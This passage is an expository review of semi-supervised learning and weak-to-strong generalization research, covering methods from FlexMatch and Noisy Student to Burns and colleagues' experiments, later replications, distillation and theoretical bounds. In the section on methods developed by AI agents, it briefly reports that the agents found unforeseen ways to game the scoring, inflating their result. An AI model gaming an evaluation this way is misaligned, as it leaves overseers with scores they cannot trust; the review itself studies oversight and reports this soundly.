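A fixed threshold of 0.95 excludes most images early in training, and may exclude a difficult class for much longer. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives each class its own threshold. The program counts the unlabelled images it has confidently assigned to each class and divides by the count for the largest class to get a ratio β. It then sets the class's threshold to 0.95 × β / (2 − β). If the largest class is ships, with 5,000 images, and cats have 2,000, the ratio for cats is 0.4 and their threshold drops to 0.24, while the threshold for ships stays at 0.95. At the start of training, when the images not yet confidently assigned outnumber those in any class, the program divides by the number of unassigned images instead, so that all thresholds begin low.

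On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, this method cut the error rate from 46.4% to 39.9%, but on house numbers with 1,000 labels it raised the error rate from 2.0% to 6.7%. This is probably because the method treats a low count of pseudolabels as a sign that a class is hard to learn. Some digits are rarer than others in house numbers, so it lowers the threshold for accepting their pseudolabels even when they aren't hard to learn.

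*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also dropped the fixed threshold of 0.95. Its general threshold starts at one divided by the number of classes, which almost any prediction passes, and then follows the network's average confidence on unlabelled images. Each class's threshold is a fraction of the general threshold, lower for classes that the network predicts less often. With four labels per class on STL-10, another set of photographs, FreeMatch's error rate was 13.6 percentage points lower than FlexMatch's. SoftMatch, which *LabelBench* describes, has no cut-off and gives doubtful pseudolabels less weight.

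Another fix is to correct the predictions themselves. If 10% of the labelled images are cats but the network's recent predictions are 20% cats, the program halves every "cat" probability, then rescales each image's probabilities to add up to 1 before applying the threshold. This is the neural-network version of the quota in self-training. Adding it to FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels lowered the error rate from 50.0% to 40.1%, close to the 39.9% that FlexMatch reached. The correction assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples have the same class proportions.

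### Students as large as their teachers

In FixMatch, the teacher and the student are the same network. Other methods, closer to the original self-training loop, finish training the teacher before starting a new student.

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) trained a teacher network on CIFAR-100, then trained an identical student from new random weights to reproduce the teacher's soft labels on the same images, with no unlabelled data. The teacher's test error was 17.69% and the student's was 16.69%. Training the student on the true labels as well raised its error slightly, to 16.93%.

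The teachers generally classified all of their training images correctly, so their most probable classes were almost always the true labels. The student therefore had few errors to correct, even though this result looks like a clear case of a student correcting its teacher. It gained from the teachers' other probabilities, which can show, for example, that a particular maple tree looks rather like an oak.

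Furlanello and colleagues tested this by shuffling the probabilities of all classes except the top one, which keeps the teacher's confidence but scrambles the information about which classes are similar. The student's error rate was 17.43%, so about a quarter of the one-point gain remained. Students trained by earlier students improved for a generation or two and then stopped improving. Averaging several generations helped more, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found on CIFAR-10 that averaging networks trained independently from scratch works better.

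The paper has a less famous experiment that comes close to the weak-to-strong setting. Four weaker networks of a different design each taught a copy of the network above, which has an error rate of 17.69% when it learns from true labels. That figure can serve as the ceiling for calculating the performance gap recovered:

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's error | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
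| 0.4 million | 30.05% | 24.93% | 0.41 |
| 1.5 million | 25.32% | 18.49% | 0.90 |
| 9 million | 20.88% | 17.52% | 1.05 |
| 36 million | 19.08% | 16.79% | 1.65 |

With the two best teachers, the student did better than with true labels, which is how PGR can exceed 1. These results are impressive for 2018, but they make the method look better than it is. Each teacher had already been trained on the true labels of the images it labelled for the student, so its labels were probably much more accurate than its predictions on test images. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem by having the teacher label held-out examples.

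### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, went back to unlabelled images, and used a great many of them. ImageNet is a standard test with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million labelled training images. They ran this procedure:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled images. The first was EfficientNet-B7, with 66 million parameters.
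2. Start from 300 million unlabelled images, and keep those that a small network classifies with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class. Duplicate images in classes that have too few. The result is 130 million images, 81 million of them different.
3. Let the teacher give each of these a soft label, working from the clean image.
4. Train a student of equal or larger size on the true labels and pseudolabels together, while adding noise. The noise consists of strong image distortions and of randomly switching off parts of the student.
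5. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 3.

The student was EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters. It scored 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% in three successive rounds. The first teacher had scored 85.0%, and EfficientNet-L2 trained with only the true labels scored 85.5%, so the larger network added 0.5 points and the pseudolabels added 2.9. The last round also doubled the number of unlabelled images in each training batch. In a separate test, the same doubling raised a similar student from 87.4% to 87.9% with the same teacher, so the better labels may not have contributed to the gain in round three.

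The improvement was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. EfficientNet-L2 scored 49.6% after ordinary training and 83.7% after the three rounds.

Xie and colleagues thought that the student needed noise to avoid simply copying its teacher. They tested this with EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student, removing the noise only for unlabelled images. The network scored 84.0% with true labels alone, 85.1% with pseudolabels and full noise, 84.6% without image distortions, and 84.3% with no noise. Adding noise to the teacher as well lowered the score to 84.4%. Noise accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1-point gain, and Xie and colleagues guessed that the rest came from randomness in training. In an experiment with only 1.3 million unlabelled images, the student without noise scored 83.2%, compared with 83.3% from true labels alone.

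They also concluded that a larger student learns more from the same teacher. EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.3%. When it taught another B0, the student reached 77.9%, and when it taught the larger B1, the student reached 79.5%. But B1 already scores 79.2% on true labels, so most of that advantage was there before the teacher was involved. Putting their separate results side by side makes this easier to see:

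| Student | True labels only | Smaller teacher | Equal-sized teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| B5 | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.1% |

A weaker teacher's labels helped a stronger student in every row, but by only 0.3 to 0.7 points, and labels from a teacher as strong as the student helped more.

The true labels were essential too. B0 scored 72.6% when trained on pseudolabelled images alone, compared with 77.3% when trained on true labels. Part of the drop must come from the images, which did not match ImageNet well even after filtering. Still, Noisy Student is only weak evidence that a student can surpass its teacher on pseudolabels alone, since its students did so only when they also trained on 1.3 million true labels.

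### Speech recognition

In *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained speech recognition models on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks and 860 hours without transcripts. They added noise by blanking out stretches of time and bands of frequency in the student's recordings. The first model got 5.5% of words wrong on clean test recordings and 16.9% on harder ones. After four rounds of self-training, the error rates were 4.5% and 9.5%.

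Two details probably mattered a lot. Park and colleagues combined the teacher's scores with those of a language model trained on a large body of text. The language model gives "recognize speech" a higher probability than "wreck a nice beach" without using the audio, so like the reranker in parsing, it added information the student lacked. Using it at test time as well lowered the error rates to 4.2% and 8.6%. Park and colleagues also began with only the highest-scoring transcripts and relaxed the standard each round. Six models with gradual filtering did better than three with faster filtering, at similar amounts of data.

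On a second task, with 960 transcribed hours and a much larger untranscribed collection, the same approach lowered the error rates from 1.9% and 4.1% to 1.7% and 3.4%. Gradual filtering no longer helped, because the first teacher was already so good that its transcripts varied little in quality.

### When the student is already pretrained

All the image networks described above started from random weights. Today a student is more likely to start as a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of data. *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) is an early example of combining pretraining with self-training. The teacher and every student started from speech models pretrained on unlabelled audio, and keeping all the teacher's transcripts worked better in this case than filtering them.

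Pretraining may already have taught the student whatever it could learn from the unlabelled examples. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested this for image models, using new test sets on which pretrained models do poorly without further training, so that there was room to improve. It compared representative semi-supervised methods with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of weights, on the few true labels alone. Fine-tuning on those labels often did as well as the semi-supervised methods.

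This makes sense because in FixMatch, a network trained from scratch learns from the unlabelled images which photographs belong together, and a handful of labels is then enough to name the groups. A pretrained network can already separate most of these groups. Fine-tuning it on the true labels also takes far less compute than a million steps of FixMatch, so it is the sensible thing to try first and the baseline that any pseudolabelling scheme for a pretrained student should have to beat.

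Zhang and colleagues still used pseudolabels, with the fine-tuned models as teachers in plain self-training. They combined predictions from several pretrained models and several fine-tuning methods to get more reliable labels. As in tri-training, this relies on the models making different mistakes. They report that this simple approach was effective.

A foundation model can also label images from the class names alone, without any true labels for the task. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) uses such predictions as noisy pseudolabels for semi-supervised training. The foundation model is the teacher rather than the student, so this is closer to distillation than to weak-to-strong training.

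It is unclear how far the 2025 result on fine-tuning carries over to language models. The result also depends on the strong model having a few correct labels to learn from, which nobody can supply in the case that Burns and colleagues care about.

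## Fine-tuning a stronger pretrained model on weak labels

To show how true labels could run out, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. In 2023, developers steered language models mainly by rewarding the answers that human raters preferred. If raters can't tell whether the code is safe to run, their ratings will contain mistakes that nobody can correct.

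No system at the time was that far ahead of its raters, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human raters. They chose tasks that had true labels, hid those labels from the student, and then used them to measure how much it had learned. The experiment needs no human raters, so it is quick to repeat with other models and tasks. The comparison is imperfect, partly because small models may not make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

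### The 2023 experiment

The small teacher trained on one half of the data with true labels, then labelled the other half for the large student. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the teacher and student with a ceiling, which is a copy of the large model trained on true labels. The largest model was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, and the others shared its general architecture and pretraining data. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

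The first group of tasks were 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice question became several questions of the form "is this the right answer?" They kept the two classes balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The teacher gave soft labels.

The second task was chess puzzles. The model read the moves that led to a position and had to write the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and gave hard labels for another 50,000.

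The third task, reward modelling, was closest to the original worry. Given two replies to the same user, a reward model predicts which one a human rater preferred. Developers then train a chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The data had been used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | With a larger student | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
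| 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even at very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 at small gaps | PGR fell | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement | Extra training on the replies themselves |

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of task, teacher and student. This is stronger evidence than Noisy Student's results, because these students had no true labels to train on. But the chess results show that beating the teacher is not a demanding test. GPT-4's pretraining data included many chess games, so a large model could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. In some cases, fine-tuning on a much weaker teacher's labels made the model worse.

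Burns and colleagues did not settle why the language tasks went so much better than reward modelling. One clue is that the largest models could do many of the language tasks when prompted with just five examples. When those examples had weak labels, the largest students did about as well as, or better than, they did with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. The models were probably already close to doing these tasks, and their pretraining text may have included similar questions.

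That can't be the whole explanation, though. In a separate image experiment, AlexNet, a network from 2012, supplied the labels for training models that had first learned from images without any class labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet.

### Letting the student disagree

With plain fine-tuning, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, and at wide gaps their accuracy often began to fall before they had finished one pass through the data. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

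*L* = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *w*) + α × CE(*f*, *s*)

Here CE is cross-entropy, *f* is the student's probability for "yes", *w* is the teacher's soft label, and *s* is *f* rounded to 0 or 1. The cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1, which matches the balanced classes. The weight α rises from 0 during the first fifth of training and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

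Using the formula is the same as training on one blended label, (1 − α)*w* + α*s*. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 (*w*), while the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1 (*s*). Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training pushes the student slightly further from the teacher.

Even if the teacher were certain of "no", the blended label would be 0.75. Once α passes 0.5, no weak label can overturn the student's answer on the same example, however confident the teacher is, though the answer can still change because of what the student learns from other examples. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. The student therefore has to learn the right task from the weak labels before then, because afterwards it trains mostly on its own answers.

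With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and when the gap between teacher and student was narrow, it sometimes had little effect or lowered accuracy. This is to be expected, because the loss favours the student's predictions over the teacher's labels, which helps most when the student is far better than its teacher.

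Lee's Pseudo-Label loss has almost the same form, including the rising weight, but uses true labels instead of weak ones. Without the rounding, the second term becomes the entropy that Grandvalet and Bengio minimized. Burns and colleagues tried that version, but it generally worked less well in fine-tuning. Such confidence terms also failed when the classes were very unbalanced or without the moving cut-off.

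The cut-off requires a small number of classes in known proportions, so the method doesn't carry over directly to tasks like writing a chess move or an essay. One alternative needs no cut-off and makes a new label by multiplying the teacher's and student's probabilities. In early tests on two language tasks, it beat plain fine-tuning but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

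In chess, PGR was high when the student was only a little larger than its teacher and low when it was much larger. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, which splits the gap into smaller steps. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy levelled off as students grew under direct teaching, but kept rising with bootstrapping.

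In early experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap between the weak and strong models widened, so there was no obvious reason to prefer small steps from one model to the next.

Training through a chain of intermediate models can work better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly, even if PGR is the same at every gap. Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on true labels, and PGR is 0.4 whenever one teaches another. If the smallest teaches the largest directly, the largest reaches 44%. If each model instead teaches the next largest, the second reaches 28%, the third about 41% and the largest about 56%.

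So bootstrapping should help unless PGR is clearly higher at wide gaps. It didn't help reward modelling, possibly because a student trained on weak labels is a worse teacher than its accuracy implies. The next model may find it just as hard to correct the mistakes that the student failed to correct.

Reward modelling did improve when Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, before showing it any weak labels. This extra training did not use the replies' ratings. It raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even compared with a ceiling model that had the same extra training. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, which may have given the student information that its teacher could not.

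### Old and new methods side by side

| | Older methods | Burns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding confidence | Entropy minimization, Pseudo-Label | Confidence loss |
| Keeping classes in proportion | Quotas, corrected predictions | Half of each batch rounds to each class |
| Repeating the process | Self-training, where the student becomes the next teacher | Bootstrapping, with a larger student each time |
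| Using inputs without labels | EM on unlabelled documents | Predicting the text of unrated replies |
| Student's starting point | Usually random weights or a few labelled examples | Extensive pretraining |
| True labels in the student's training | A few, usually kept throughout | None |
| Gap between teacher and student | Usually none, or a modest difference in size | Up to several orders of magnitude of compute |

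The first four rows are close matches, but several other older techniques didn't help in this setting. Having the student reword each input and give consistent answers, much as FixMatch does with distorted images, brought no improvement on the language datasets tested. Averaging the student's weights over time, as in Mean Teacher, didn't improve results on them either. Adding noise to the weak labels made them harder to copy but didn't improve the final result, and stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the student, made no significant difference. These were early trials without careful tuning. Pretraining may also have already given the student the benefits of these techniques, as seems to happen with pretrained image models.

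In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the student's pretraining matters. As students, they used 154 saved copies of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at different points in pretraining. Models from the same families with about one billion parameters provided the weak labels, which marked which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia copies did not outperform their teacher, but later ones did, by a margin that grew with further pretraining and then levelled off.

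The design made a pattern like this likely, because Yao and colleagues froze each student and trained only a simple classifier on top, so the student could use only what it had learned in pretraining. They also proved, for a simplified mathematical model of a hard task, that a student starting from random weights learns essentially nothing in the available training time, even from true labels. The same student can beat its teacher if it starts close enough to the right answer.

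Yao and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining isn't essential for every task. For example, Furlanello and colleagues trained student models without pretraining that beat weaker teachers. For large language models, though, the checkpoints are good evidence that the improvement depends on what the student learned during pretraining.

### Replications with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment on the original study's 22 datasets and a few others, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. On four datasets, the teacher, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its teacher on the other 21.

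Most attempts to improve on this failed. In two successive rounds, EleutherAI had the student relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but results didn't improve consistently. Training only on examples where the student was unsure didn't clearly help. Simple classifiers trained on the student's internal activations also did poorly, whether they replaced the student, corrected its labels or filtered out suspicious ones.

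The confidence loss came closest to working, beating ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, it would win this often by luck only about 1% of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which also account for the size of each difference, gave chances of 13.5% and 7.9%. The wins must therefore have been mostly small and some of the losses larger. A weak effect is consistent with the 2023 results, where the confidence loss did little for models of roughly this size.

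EleutherAI suggested that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain the failures, but students often still fell short of the ceiling. Either some knowledge remained to be elicited, or true labels taught the ceiling model something it didn't already know, and the experiment can't show which.

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested whether one student could learn several skills from weak labels at once. They used eight datasets, including mathematics, planning and fact-checking, and Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A student trained on all eight datasets together did about as well as separate students trained on each. Giving it worse labels for one skill hardly reduced its performance on the others.

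Zhou and colleagues also had a student relabel the data for a second copy of itself, and the second copy was less accurate than the first. Mixing in the original weak labels helped, but the weak labels alone gave better results. They attribute this to overconfidence, since a model's own labels mostly repeat the answers it already tends to give. Together with the EleutherAI result, this suggests that bootstrapping needs a more capable model at each step, and that another round with the same model adds little.

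To solve this, they trained another model to select weak labels. It learned to accept examples on which the teacher and student agreed and to reject the student's version where they disagreed. They then trained the student on all the weak labels, followed by the selected ones. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, this raised PGR from about 0.3 to about 0.5. In another test, with teachers of up to 32 billion parameters and students of up to 72 billion, PGR stayed above 0.3.

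### Selected labels and longer chains

By 2026, the student often far outperformed its teacher before any fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used Qwen3-0.6B to teach larger models to answer multiple-choice questions. The teacher scored 52.6% on average. Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% without fine-tuning, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 87.0% after training on true labels. The usual formula therefore gives it a PGR of 0.78 before any fine-tuning, so the paper measured progress from the student's score before fine-tuning instead of from the teacher's score.

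They also trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each answer was right, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. Training on these labels raised the 14-billion-parameter student to 87.1%, the same as training on true labels. Randomly chosen weak labels had already closed most of the gap on this task, so the filter could add little.

It had a larger effect in chess, where Uzunoğlu and colleagues also returned to bootstrapping. They started with a teacher that solved only 6.9% of puzzles, then used each student to teach a larger one, up to Qwen3-14B. The table gives that model's final score.

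| Weak labels | Directly from the smallest model | Through the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Chosen by the filter | 44.1% | 48.2% |

With the same number of true labels, the model scored 40.0%. The chain added only one point with random labels but about four with filtered ones. This fits the idea that bootstrapping stalls when each model is trained on the previous model's mistakes.

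Weak labels beat true ones by eight points mostly because the filter chose puzzles that were easier than average. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles from direct teaching but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves. A fairer ceiling would have let the model trained on true labels choose its puzzles too.

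The filter also has to learn from examples with true labels. These came from the same collection of puzzles for chess, but from a different test for the multiple-choice questions, which is closer to the case where nobody can label the target task. Before fine-tuning, none of the models solved any chess puzzles under the scoring used here, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to give an answer. This makes the results hard to compare with those from 2023, where larger models could already solve some puzzles.

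### Passing on what the teacher learned

When the student starts out better than its teacher, copying the teacher's answers can make it worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The student initially solved 56.7% of the problems, and its teacher, a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning, solved 51.3%. Training the student to match the teacher lowered its score to about 50%.

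Their solution was to pass on only what the teacher had learned from its reinforcement learning:

1. Train a small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and keep a copy from before the training.
2. Have the large model write its own solutions.
3. At each word or word fragment, compare the probabilities that the two copies of the small model give to the large model's likeliest next choices.
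4. Make a choice more likely if training raised its probability in the small model, and less likely if training lowered it.
5. Penalize the large model for moving too far from where it started.

In the idealized version of the method, the student's new probability for an answer is proportional to

(student's old probability) × (teacher after / teacher before)^(1/α)

where α now sets the strength of the penalty in step 5. Suppose the small model used to check its work 10% of the time and does so 30% of the time after training, while the large model already checks 40% of the time. Copying the teacher would lower the large model's rate to 30%. With α = 1, the formula instead multiplies "check" by 3 and "don't check" by 0.7/0.9, which raises the rate to 72%.

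This method raised the student's score from 56.7% to 63.1%. With the same teacher, which scored 51.3%, it also raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 48.3% to 58.3%. That transfer took about four hours on eight A100 processors, not counting the training of the small model.

Other methods from the same year share this idea, and *Allspark* (2026) describes it as common in recent work. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between a better and a worse small model to the student's original predictions and trains the student on the result. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trains the student with its own reinforcement learning and uses the small model's change only to strengthen some of the updates. This method still needs answers that a program can check.

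These results are impressive, but they are less relevant to the problem Burns and colleagues had in mind. The small model learned from checked answers, so its signal comes indirectly from true labels. The method also needs copies of the teacher from before and after its training, and it is unclear what would replace them if the teacher were a person.

### Methods developed by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned research on this problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked in parallel and could propose ideas, run experiments, and share code and findings. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

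Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using a combined 800 hours of work and costing about $18,000. They did better when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon concentrated on a few ideas such as self-training.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses expectation-maximization. It first gets the untrained student's preference from several differently worded prompts and estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of each kind. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's preference with the teacher's label. Suppose the student gives reply A a 30% chance of being the better one, and the teacher picks A. If the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't, A's chance rises only to 43%,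 so the new label still favours B. The method trains the student on these soft labels, then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability. It does this twice.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, combines several of the older ideas. It searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. Examples where this direction agrees with the teacher get more weight in training, much as co-training relies on agreement between two views. A further round of training rewards confident predictions that reverse when the replies swap places. The final answer combines the answers of 16 students.

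The score of 0.97 probably overestimates what these methods would achieve elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they found several ways to game the score that Wen and colleagues hadn't foreseen. A fairer test applied two of the methods to new datasets, with only their settings adjusted. The best method worked on both mathematics and code, but the other worked only on mathematics. The untrained student's own predictions were much weaker on code.

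Wen and colleagues also tried the expectation-maximization method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preference data. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they had the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first.

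## Predicting when the student will beat its teacher

Wen and colleagues found that the same way of using weak labels can work well for one pair of models and fail for another. Theorists have tried to explain such differences by looking for conditions under which a student must beat its teacher. They disagree about what keeps the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, and each result depends on assumptions that are hard to check on real data.

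### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

A student that must give every input in a cluster the same label will correct the teacher's mistakes in any cluster where most of the teacher's labels are right. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for neural networks, using overlapping neighbourhoods instead of clusters. Two images are neighbours if small alterations, such as cropping or shifting, could turn both into the same picture. As in FixMatch, training penalizes the student for labelling an altered image differently from the original.

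The proof needs two assumptions. One is expansion, which Balcan and colleagues had used for co-training. Here it means that any small set of images from one class has a neighbourhood within that class at least *c* times as large as the set. The other is separation, which means that altering an image hardly ever moves it into another class. The share of images for which it can is μ. Suppose the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class and *c* is greater than 3. Then the student that best balances agreement with the teacher against consistency satisfies

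student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher's error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, *c* is 5 and μ is zero, the student's error is at most 5%. Suppose a student copies the teacher's wrong labels on 4% of the images. Because *c* is 5, the neighbourhood of those images contains at least 20% of all images. The teacher mislabelled only 10%, so at least 10% of the images are neighbours that it labelled correctly. A consistent student must get these wrong too, so it disagrees with the teacher on at least 10% of the images in order to agree on 4%. It would fit the teacher's labels better by correcting the 4%.

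The two penalties are equal at 2.5%, where the neighbourhood contains 12.5% of all images, including correctly labelled ones that make up at least 2.5% of all images. The student can therefore copy wrong labels on at most 2.5% of the images. By a similar argument, it can get at most another 2.5% wrong where the teacher was right, so its total error is at most 5%.

Real training images are too far apart to be neighbours in this sense. The assumption is about all the images that could occur, and the network's consistency has to generalise to images it has never seen. To illustrate this, Wei and colleagues searched everything an image generator could produce and found correctly classified images close to the misclassified ones. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

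Stronger distortions make neighbourhoods larger, which raises *c* as long as the distorted images stay in their class. This may partly explain why FixMatch needed strong distortions to work. But the theorem is hard to apply directly because the training loss it analyses includes *c*, which nobody knows for a real collection of images. The consistency penalty also counts an image as a failure if even one permitted alteration changes the student's answer.

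### Teachers that leave examples unlabelled

A teacher can also be a simple rule that labels a few examples and abstains on the rest. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) distinguish two ways a student might improve on such a teacher. The student may be more accurate than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled, which they call pseudolabel correction, and it may also do well on the examples the teacher left unlabelled, which they call coverage expansion.

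Earlier theory did not explain very well how a student corrects its teacher's errors or handles examples the teacher left unlabelled. Lang and colleagues applied an existing bound for rule-based labels to a case with two equally common classes. If the rules are wrong 10% of the time, the bound guarantees only that the student's error rate is at most 36% on the examples they labelled, and it counts every unlabelled example as an error. The theorem for self-training explains correction better, but applying it here means treating each abstention as a mistake, so it holds only if the teacher labels at least two-thirds of the examples.

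Lang and colleagues allow any definition of neighbours in which, if one example is a neighbour of another, the reverse is also true. The neighbours of a review, for example, could be its paraphrases. A student is robust on an example if it gives the same label to the example and its neighbours. They also prove versions of their bounds for students that are robust only on average. For instance, if a student changes its answer on 1% of random paraphrases, at most 10% of the reviews can have more than 10% of their paraphrases labelled differently from the review itself.

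Expansion is measured between two groups of examples from the same class. It is 0.5 if the neighbours of any set in one group make up at least half as large a share of the other group. For example, a set containing 20% of one group must have neighbours that make up at least 10% of the other. For pseudolabel correction, the two groups are the examples the teacher labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly. A robust student that gets many of the first group right must also get their neighbours in the second group right, where it will disagree with the teacher.

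The bounds require expansion only for sets that the student could get right or wrong as a whole, and a simple classifier can produce relatively few of these. This makes it possible, in principle, to estimate expansion from a finite sample.

For the unlabelled examples of a class, and leaving out terms for very small sets and for examples on which the student isn't robust, the bound is

student's error ≤ (*d* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α))

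Here α is the teacher's error rate on the examples it labelled in that class, *d* is how often the student disagrees with those labels, and *c* is the expansion from the unlabelled examples to the labelled ones.

Blum and Mitchell's co-training result is a special case. Suppose the teacher's input is the links to a web page, the student's input is the page's text, and two examples are neighbours if they have the same page text. The student is then perfectly robust, because neighbours give it identical inputs. If the two views are independent given the class, any set of page texts is equally common among the correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and unlabelled examples, so *c* is 1. The bound becomes (*d* − α)/(1 − 2α).

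With two classes, a student with error rate *e* disagrees with a teacher with error rate α when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate is *d* = *e*(1 − α) + (1 − *e*)α, so *e* = (*d* − α)/(1 − 2α). For example, if the teacher errs on 20% of the pages and the student disagrees with 23% of its labels, the student's error rate is 5%.

### A teacher that knows two words

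Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews from IMDb, using 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Their teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contains "horrible" more often. Otherwise it abstains, which it does for 94% of the reviews.

The student was a linear classifier that used the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Lang and colleagues left SentenceBERT unchanged and trained the classifier on the teacher's labels.

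The teacher mislabels a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden". To find such a review's neighbours, Lang and colleagues had one language model paraphrase it without "incredible" or "horrible", the two words the teacher relies on, leaving "a burden". GPT-4 then rewrote the paraphrase with the opposite word, as "a horrible burden", which the teacher labels correctly. A good student should give all three versions the same label.

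There were too many candidate sets to search for the one with the worst expansion, so they trained the student five times on different random parts of the data and used the lowest expansion they found. The table covers only reviews that the teacher labelled. The student's disagreement and error are the worst of the five runs.

| True class | Teacher's error | Expansion | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
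|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student improved on its teacher for negative reviews, where the bound is well below the teacher's error rate. For positive reviews, the bound does not guarantee any improvement, and the student did not improve in the worst run.

However, Lang and colleagues left out the term for examples on which the student isn't robust, so these bounds are only estimates. In their separate table of averages, the student's error rate on the negative reviews is 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That is inconsistent with a worst case of 4% and suggests that some runs exceeded the bound. On the positive reviews, the student averaged 69.1% accuracy, slightly better than the teacher's 67.1%. The runs varied too much for this difference to mean anything, but a gain is possible even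 when the bound is above the teacher's error rate.

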